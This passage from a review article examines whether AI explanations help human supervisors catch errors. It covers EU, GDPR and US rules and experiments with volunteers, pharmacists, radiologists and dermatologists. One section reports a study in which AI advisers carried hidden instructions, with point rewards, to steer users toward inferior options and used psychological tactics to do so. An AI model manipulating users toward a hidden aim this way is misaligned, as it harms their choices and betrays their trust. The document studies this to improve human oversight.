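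More importantly, people's preference for an explanation does not show that it improves their decisions. None of these projects gave one group the explanation it wanted, withheld it from another and counted the errors each group caught. In their drawings, one group of graders added a chatbot with a human name, another a penguin that danced or smiled at good student answers, and a third a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange ones. These features might make a dull job more bearable, which could help people stay attentive, but Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may also increase bias. The drawings do not show whether the features would help graders find errors. Requests for confidence scores or written reasons are more sensible, but they are also only stated preferences.

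Explanations have had mixed effects on professionals' measured performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI, 13 of which tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse. Explanations could raise trust in wrong advice as well as right advice. In one study, the experts who found the explanations useful performed worse. This gap between preference and performance also appears when people review an agent's work.

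The interviews are more useful as a list of explanation features to test. Some look more promising than others in theory. The scientists' interest in omissions deserves serious attention because the supervisor usually doesn't already know what was left out. The graders and doctors who asked for confidence scores, however, had no way to know whether the scores would be calibrated.

### What European law owes the supervisor

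The EU AI Act (2024) places its heaviest duties on those who provide or deploy *high-risk* systems. A *provider* develops a system, and a *deployer*, such as a hospital, uses it. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, capabilities, limitations, expected accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures.

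Most of this information describes the system in general. The instructions for the pharmacy agent might warn that it performs worse when a patient has only one recent kidney reading, but the pharmacist would still have to notice that this patient has only one. Article 13 also requires information on the system's ability to explain its output, where applicable, but it doesn't require a written reason for every recommendation.

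Article 14 comes closer to the pharmacist's problem. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine too much;
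- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system.

The EU AI Act's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses the complaint that pharmacists may be responsible for an AI system they cannot restrain.

Article 14 sets a goal without specifying how to meet it, so a provider could try a short rationale, an action trace, a training course or some combination. This flexibility seems wise given how little anyone knows about what works, but it also makes compliance hard to judge. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight that responds partly to Article 14, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They also warn that poorly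 designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

None of these three articles applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety law covers, such as medical devices. The pharmacy agent would probably belong to the second group if it counted as high-risk. The Commission may limit specific requirements for products in that group where other EU rules protect people at least equally well.

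If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its operators only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Vendors may replace the language model inside an agent every few months, and it is unclear which of these updates will count as a significant change.

The Omnibus also weakened a duty that would have helped supervisors use whatever explanation they get. Companies originally had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies now have to support staff in developing that knowledge but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

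### What European law owes the affected person

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right exists even when a human supervisor made the final decision. It doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

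Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not change its date. Its practical effect is doubtful for now. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which determine what Article 86 covers, also do not apply until December 2027. The leniency towards older systems may limit the article's effect further. Even after December 2027, the man taking metformin would probably gain nothing from it, since reviewing hospital prescriptions is not among the uses in Annex III.

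EU data protection law already gives people a firmer right when a decision is fully automated. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice considered this right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy, and she wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating.

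The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so that she could give her view and contest the decision. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. This resembles a counterfactual test whose result goes to the customer instead of an engineer. If the agency objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

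This right applies only to automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated producing a credit score as an automated decision in itself when a lender draws strongly on it. A system whose supervisor approves everything it recommends may therefore still fall under these rules.

### Medical software and credit in the United States

In the United States, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which the FDA regulates, but a 2016 statute exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reproduces the fourth criterion, which is that the software must be intended to enable the professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she need not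 rely primarily on them. Software that fails this criterion isn't illegal, but it loses the exemption.

The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) dates from 29 January and replaces one from earlier that month. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. As with Article 13, most of this is about the system in general. But an article in the National Law Review reports that the software should also give the professional relevant facts about the particular patient, as well as other known and unknown factors. An imaging schedule that the agent never opened is an example of an unknown factor, so the guidance gives developers a reason to disclose it.

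The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, according to a separate article in the National Law Review. The pharmacy agent's hold on tonight's dose would presumably count against it because the hold is automated. Whether the pharmacist's one-minute limit would count as urgency is less clear, because the time pressure comes from her queue rather than the patient's condition. Either way, she can't use an explanation that takes six minutes to check.

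The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the FDA will not enforce device requirements for software that provides a single clinically appropriate recommendation. This makes it easier to offer a doctor one answer instead of a list. It is unclear whether "stop metformin" qualifies when halving the dose is also defensible. A pharmacist who sees only one of these options may not think of the other.

The US credit rules, in contrast, protect the applicant. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The official commentary to the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and advises that more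 than four are unlikely to help. In the terms used in explanation research, the reasons must be faithful even if they aren't plausible. For example, if the age of a car was a principal reason for refusing a loan, the lender must say so even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

### Two readers with different needs

| Rule | Who must receive the explanation | What it must contain | Must anyone test that it works? |
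|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The deployer, such as a hospital | Purpose, capabilities, limits, accuracy, risks and oversight measures | The Act prescribes no test with readers |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (same dates) | The supervisor | No fixed text; whatever she needs to understand, interpret and override the system | The provider must assess the oversight measures, but no experiment with supervisors is compulsory |
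| EU AI Act, Article 86 (since August 2026) | The affected person, on request | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | The person subject to an automated decision, on request | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | No, though an authority or court can examine a disputed explanation |
| US exemption for decision support, criterion 4 | The health professional | The basis of the recommendation, in a form she can review independently | The criterion concerns the software's purpose, not how well professionals perform |
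| US Regulation B | The credit applicant | Specific principal reasons that match the factors considered | No |

None of these rules requires a comparison of decisions made with and without the explanation. Under the American exemption, software that meets the fourth criterion can avoid FDA review on the assumption that professionals are able to check its recommendations. This is awkward because software that fails the criterion may face a review that includes tests with users, and such tests could show whether that assumption is true.

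The person affected by a decision and the professional supervising the agent need different things from an explanation. A loan applicant reads it after the decision, usually without knowing much about lending, and wants to contest the refusal or do better next time. If the stated reason is false, she will try to fix the wrong problem, so the explanation must be faithful to the agent's actual reasons. The loan officer reads it before the decision and has to find out whether the agent is wrong, which she can sometimes do even if the explanation is unfaithful.

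In practice, the same text may serve both readers. Suppose an agent recommends refusing a loan mainly because the applicant has changed jobs often, but its rationale cites the applicant's debts. The loan officer confirms the amount in seconds. She can honestly give the debts as the reason if she decides for herself that they justify a refusal, but if she just accepts the recommendation and copies the rationale into the refusal letter, she tells the applicant something false. The doctors in Toronto, who wanted explanations partly to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, would run the same risk.

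## Experiments with members of the public

The laws on explanations don't require anyone to check whether an explanation improves decisions. Researchers have tested this many times, usually with volunteers, recruited online or at universities, who judge a series of recommendations.

### How the experiments work

In the standard design, researchers choose questions with known answers and divide participants into three groups. The first group answers alone, the second sees an AI's recommendation, and the third sees the recommendation with an explanation. Some of the recommendations are wrong. Comparing the first two groups shows what the recommendation adds, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds. Without the second group, researchers can easily credit the explanation with gains that came from the recommendation.

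Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. Participants accept its right answers at rate *h*, and find the right answer despite a wrong recommendation at rate *r*. Their accuracy is then

*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

An explanation that only makes people more trusting raises *h* and lowers *r*, so its effect on accuracy depends on *a*, which the researchers choose. They usually make the AI wrong on 20% to 40% of the questions, because rarer errors would make the experiment too long. A participant sees four errors in ten questions if the AI is right 60% of the time, but would have to answer 80 questions to see four if it were right 95% of the time.

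### Two experiments from 2021

In many early studies the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it looked like a success. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) instead used an AI about as accurate as the participants. They judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve on showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

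In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing as a remedy for over-reliance on AI. They asked 199 participants to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

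These two experiments left open whether any explanation helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and whether people will put up with it. The first question is more pressing now that language models can produce a fluent explanation for any answer.

### Written reasons and probabilities

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid with one picture missing and eight options to fill the gap. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a short text by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered.

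Students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. So the explanations made students more confident without making them more accurate, although 27 people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

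In two larger experiments, each student saw only one kind of support. One experiment used the same type of puzzle with 100 students, and the other used LSAT questions with 80. Each group had 20 students. Each student got ten questions, and the AI was always right on six of them.

| Task | Support shown with the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's right answers | Recovered from its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
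|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The recovery rates for the puzzles have attracted the most attention. With 20 students and four wrong AI answers each, the rates correspond to recovery from 13 of 80 errors when students read an explanation and 30 of 80 when they saw probabilities. To recover, a student had to find the right option among the other seven, so some may have rejected the AI's answer without finding the right one.

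The first version of the paper presented this as a general paradox in which fluent explanations increase confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. It reported highly significant differences in recovery across the four kinds of support, but the test statistic was identical to the one for overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) compares this version with a revision from August, which has a new title, no longer uses the word "persuasion", and reports that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). If the kind of support made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 5.5% of the time. This is still some evidence that explanations hid the AI's errors, but it is much weaker than the first version implied.

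The experiment's high error rate also puts explanations at a disadvantage. If the acceptance and recovery rates for the puzzles stayed the same while the AI improved, the group with explanations would overtake the group with probabilities once the AI was right about 72% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, the group with explanations would score 81% and the group with probabilities 74%. The rates would probably change, because people notice when an AI is reliable. Still, a ranking from an experiment in which the AI was wrong 40% of the time may not apply to an agent that is wrong 5% of the time. A hospital might still prefer the probabilities if missing an error did much more harm than rejecting good advice.

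On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations ranked first on every measure, ahead of those by human experts, and only the participants who received them scored higher than the AI's own 60%. This is probably partly because readers can check a claim about an argument against the text, which is easier than checking a verbal account of a visual pattern. That explanation is consistent with Fok and Weld's argument about verification. The probabilities were also worse on the LSAT, where the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes, because the task, the model and the quality of the explanations all changed at once.

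The two larger experiments don't really support the first version's further claim that ratings such as trust and clarity are poor guides to performance. In both, students gave the highest ratings to the support that went with the best accuracy, which was probabilities on the puzzles and written explanations on the LSAT.

### How hard the explanation argues

If fluent explanations persuade people too well, a plainer style might help. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 online participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw the person's details and a prediction by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Some got no explanation, while others read one that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

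The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it didn't change significantly. Participants followed the AI more often when they read the neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. This effect was slightly weaker with the persuasive version and seemed weaker still with the extreme version, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Telling an agent to write neutrally is unlikely to prevent over-reliance, because even the neutral explanation increased reliance.

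An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Participants also took longest to decide after reading the extreme version, even though timing began only once the whole text was on the screen. A pharmacist with one minute to decide would lose time to a pushy rationale without any benefit.

Explanations had larger effects in a dermatology study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The study's preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), describes tests with 623 lay people and a group of doctors. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI showed its prediction with a confidence figure, either alone or with similar images, a heat map or a plain-language explanation by a language model.

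For lay people, the language model's explanations produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports a gain of about 13% when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong. Explanations influenced people much more in this study than in Marusich's, perhaps because few people can judge a skin lesion, while most have some idea of who earns a good salary. People who saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view also deferred to it more, which supports the idea behind cognitive forcing.

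Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest a reason explanations can both help and harm. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help, showed some of them how each input had influenced the AI's output, and counted how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. Explanations directly reduced these harmful switches. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both changes were associated with more harmful switches.

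This account is plausible but less well supported than the effects of the explanations, because the researchers measured trust and responsibility rather than assigning them at random. If correct, it would be awkward for a hospital, where the pharmacist remains responsible however good the agent's reasons sound.

### Evidence the reader can open

An explanation usually summarises evidence, and a reader might do better with the evidence itself. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use each. In the study, 208 online participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a certainty score. Participants could click to open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

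One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second group read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third group read text that only repeated the verdict and the score.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they tended to use the explanations rather than the evidence.

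This is encouraging, but the design made checking fairly easy because the documents opened in the same window and participants had up to five minutes per claim. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which the evidence was behind links to other websites, and people opened at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. A rationale in the metformin case should therefore include the two eGFR values and their dates instead of only linking to them.

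The experiment is also better evidence of how people choose what to read than of how well they judge claims. In a small trial run, people concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added the time limit and changed the task so that participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. It would be interesting to know how accurate people are when they read only the documents, because an AI that finds the right evidence may not need to argue for a verdict.

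### Confidence figures and the record on similar cases

Along with evidence for judging the case, people can use a reliability figure to judge the AI. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several such figures in an experiment with 272 people. Participants decided whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, and the AI was right about 32 of them. To produce a track record, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort the Californians into groups. Participants saw how often the AI had been right about "similar individuals", for example 82.5% of the time.

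| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Showing people the AI's overall accuracy barely helped, as one would expect, since that figure is the same for every case. The last two groups got about 33 of 40 cases right, which was significantly better than the 31 for people without AI and slightly better than the AI's 80%. However, the group without AI took part in a separate batch, so that comparison isn't fully randomised.

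*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) presents the same experiment to doctors and recommends showing the AI's record on similar cases, especially when the AI is confident but wrong. The original results don't support a particular benefit in those cases. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that its figures were suitably low for four and misleadingly high for four. Compared with people who saw only the recommendation, both the group shown confidence scores and the group shown similar-case records accepted fewer of the errors with low figures and more of those with high ones. The similar-case group accepted slightly fewer confident errors than the confidence-score group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

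Either figure therefore helps to the extent that it is calibrated, and does harm when it is high for a wrong recommendation. A track record might have another advantage, which this experiment didn't test because participants saw a percentage but not what made the cases similar. If the pharmacist read that the agent is often wrong about patients with only one recent kidney reading, she would know what to check as well as how worried to be.

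### Advisers who share your reasons

The tasks in all of these experiments had right answers. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied judgement calls in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They asked whether people care more about an adviser's conclusion or its reasons. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, showed them eight everyday dilemmas and offered three AI advisers for each. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons they cared less about. Another recommended the opposite option but gave reasons based on the person's values. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

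For example, someone who puts family first may be considering a promotion that would leave less time for the children. The first adviser might say to refuse it because refusing would leave the person free for a bigger offer later. The second might say to accept it because the money would help the person care for the children. The third might say to refuse it because being present for the children matters.

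Participants most often wanted to ask the second adviser, which agreed with their reasons but rejected their presumed choice. It received 40% of selections, about 10 percentage points more than the adviser that agreed only with their choice and 8 more than the one that agreed with both. The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting an adviser act on their behalf.

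People may like being challenged by someone who cares about the same things they do. A pharmacist who worries most about lactic acidosis might take an argument for continuing metformin more seriously if it addressed that risk. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. They also measured which adviser people preferred, not whether the adviser improved their decisions.

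### Wrong reasons and hidden aims

An explanation can be wrong even when the recommendation is right. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 136 participants identified bird species with an AI's help. The researchers varied whether the explanations were correct and how assertive they sounded, and compared participants with different levels of expertise. Both incorrect explanations and expertise affected how participants relied on the AI and how well they performed with it.

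An incorrect explanation can also do harm after the decision is made. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read incorrect explanations of correct advice picked up flawed reasoning, which then hurt their own performance. A junior pharmacist might likewise learn faulty reasoning from an agent that correctly recommends stopping certain drugs but repeatedly gives incorrect reasons. A supervisor who checks only whether the recommendations are correct would miss this.

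These explanations were mistaken, but an adviser can also mislead people on purpose. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 233 people, later published in *PNAS* (September 2026). In everyday situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend, participants rated four options, one of which was designed to be the best. They then talked to one of three AI advisers and rated the options again.

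One adviser was neutral, another had a hidden instruction to promote a particular inferior option, and a third had the same instruction plus a list of psychological tactics. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the published paper, notes that the prompt gave the adviser 100 points if the user chose the option it was told to promote, 50 for another inferior option and 0 for the best one.

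In the emotional situations, according to the preprint, participants moved to a worse option in about 42% of cases with either misleading adviser and in 13% with the neutral one. The effect was larger for purchases, at up to 38 percentage points according to the published paper. About 87% of the people whom the second adviser had misled over purchases still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

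The psychological tactics didn't reliably make the advice more effective, and they may have made participants more suspicious of it. For purchases, 29% of participants mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked when the adviser used the tactics, compared with 13% when it had the hidden aim but didn't use the tactics.

These advisers had much more opportunity to persuade than an agent does in a rationale, because the conversations lasted at least ten turns and the advisers had a profile of the user's personality. The choices were also hypothetical. But the result is still a good reason not to judge rationales by asking supervisors whether they found them helpful. A hospital would learn more by inserting some known errors into the recommendations and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

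### What the pooled results show

Single experiments vary so much in their tasks and AI systems that averages are useful, if crude. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide between options. When people were better than the AI, working with it tended to improve their results, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

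*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had also found that people who received recommendations with explanations did better than people without AI, but no better than people who received recommendations alone. Both analyses mostly cover older kinds of explanation, such as lists of influential inputs, because few experiments with fluent written reasons existed at the time. An average effect near zero can also result from explanations helping in some tasks and harming in others, as they did for Cohen's students.

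People can improve on an AI's predictions when its mistakes conflict with common sense. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people with decision-making jobs to predict bicycle rentals. They weakened the AI by training it on too little data, so that it predicted, for instance, more rentals in strong winds. Participants saw charts of how each factor affected the AI's predictions and practised on 16 cases with feedback. Their predictions were then off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the AI. A chatbot that answered questions about the charts helped no more than a fixed list of questions and answers. Everyone had the charts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the charts, the feedback or ordinary knowledge of cycling helped participants beat the AI.

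### From volunteers to experts

A volunteer who spends 20 minutes guessing incomes differs from a pharmacist in ways that could make explanations look either better or worse. The volunteer usually knows little about the task and may have only the explanation to go on, while the pharmacist can compare it with what she already knows. In the dermatology study, doctors resisted the AI's errors much better than lay people did. Professionals may also be more confident in their own answers. When Cohen's students disagreed with the AI, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for the most confident. Greater confidence would protect an expert from bad advice, but it could also make her reject good advice.

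In other respects the volunteers' task is easier. They see an error every few questions, which keeps them alert, and in several of these experiments they learned the right answer after each decision. A pharmacist may go a whole shift without seeing an error and never find out whether a patient should have stayed on metformin. Short experiments can't show how attentive she will be after six months.

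The experiments also did not test statements about what the AI had left unchecked, such as "the imaging schedule was not checked", which may be the most valuable part of an agent's rationale. In most of them, participants could see everything the AI had used: the whole puzzle, the LSAT passage or the table of personal details. The explanation therefore gave them no new facts, which may be one reason why it so often made no difference.

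## Experiments with professionals judging single recommendations

Expertise only partly protects professionals from wrong AI advice, and some of that protection comes from their ignoring the AI whether it is right or wrong. Most of the evidence is from medicine.

### Wrong advice from a trusted system

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The researchers simulated a new AI product that suggested a rating for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was real. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to give the product credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

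| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists read the mammograms correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misread most of them.

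*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians. In the study, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were as causes. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from sound models, and others came from models that had been deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

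The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The sound models raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the heat maps did little to help clinicians recognize that a model was biased.

A heat map doesn't explain why a region matters, so a written reason might do better. In the dermatology study that misled many lay people, doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced readers may treat it as part of the evidence. A junior pharmacist may therefore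 need more protection than a senior one against being misled by a fluent explanation, even if both know the textbook rules for metformin.

### A system that stops working

A supervisor also has to notice when a reliable system deteriorates. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They heard each recording, saw it as a graph and received a one-word recommendation from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

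The researchers then made the AI less accurate. It was correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the graphs came from different recordings than the sounds, as an extra clue.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They would have done better in the first block by accepting every recommendation. In the other three, they would have done better without the AI, because unassisted accuracy, which the researchers recorded for some participants, stayed about the same throughout.

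Only 6 of the 48 participants reported the decline without prompting, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Participants also lost confidence in their own answers. Among those who first answered alone, this confidence fell before trust did, although their unassisted answers had not become worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. The trials, as the paper describes them, also gave participants no feedback that could have corrected this impression. Even feedback may not be enough, since Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

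In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this technique, called cognitive forcing, to help, but the results showed no sign of a benefit. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The size of this gap is uncertain because each group had 24 people and individuals differed widely.

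The AI gave no written reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rationale would have exposed the malfunction. An AI that is always wrong is also unrealistic, but real malfunctions are usually subtler, and a busy doctor has more distractions than a participant wearing headphones in a quiet room. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share the monitoring, because they can see shifts across thousands of cases. A pharmacist might see only a few of the agent's errors in a month, and each would look like an isolated mistake.

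### Dermatologists who kept to their own view

Professionals also err in the opposite direction. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists working alone placed 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. They then saw the AI's position on the same scale, without any reasons, and could move their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong about 5 of the 24 lesions.

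The paper reports that accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, but rounding exaggerates the gain. The underlying counts give 63.9% and 64.9%, a gain of one point. Accuracy rose by 3 points on lesions where the AI was right and fell by 7 points where it was wrong. A dermatologist who always copied the AI would have scored 79%.

In 1,384 judgements, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them (10%). In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). So dermatologists rarely followed the AI when they disagreed with it, and they were no more likely to follow it when it was right than when it was wrong. The scoring may slightly understate the AI's influence, because an answer near the middle of the scale counted as wrong even if the dermatologist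 had moved towards the AI.

Most of the loss came from siding with the AI too rarely, whereas in the law-school experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people mainly sided with the AI in the wrong cases. More experienced dermatologists were slightly less likely to adopt the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Experience seems to have made them less responsive to the AI in general, which is a much cruder protection than recognising its errors.

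### Deciding before seeing the advice

The dermatologists, like the participants who classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's view, gave their own answers first. The dermatologists mostly kept those answers, while the other group too often gave up correct ones. The dermatologists had an average of 15 years' experience and believed that the AI was right 80% of the time. In the heart-sound experiment, participants believed that the AI was right 96% of the time, and nearly half of them had no professional experience. It seems plausible that forming a view first protects people only if they are confident enough in that view to defend it.

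The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues gives cognitive forcing more support. According to Columbia DBMI, even physicians tended to defer to the AI when its suggestion came first, and a language model's explanations had a particularly strong effect when they came first. This result is more relevant to rationales than the heart-sound result, because the heart-sound AI didn't explain anything.

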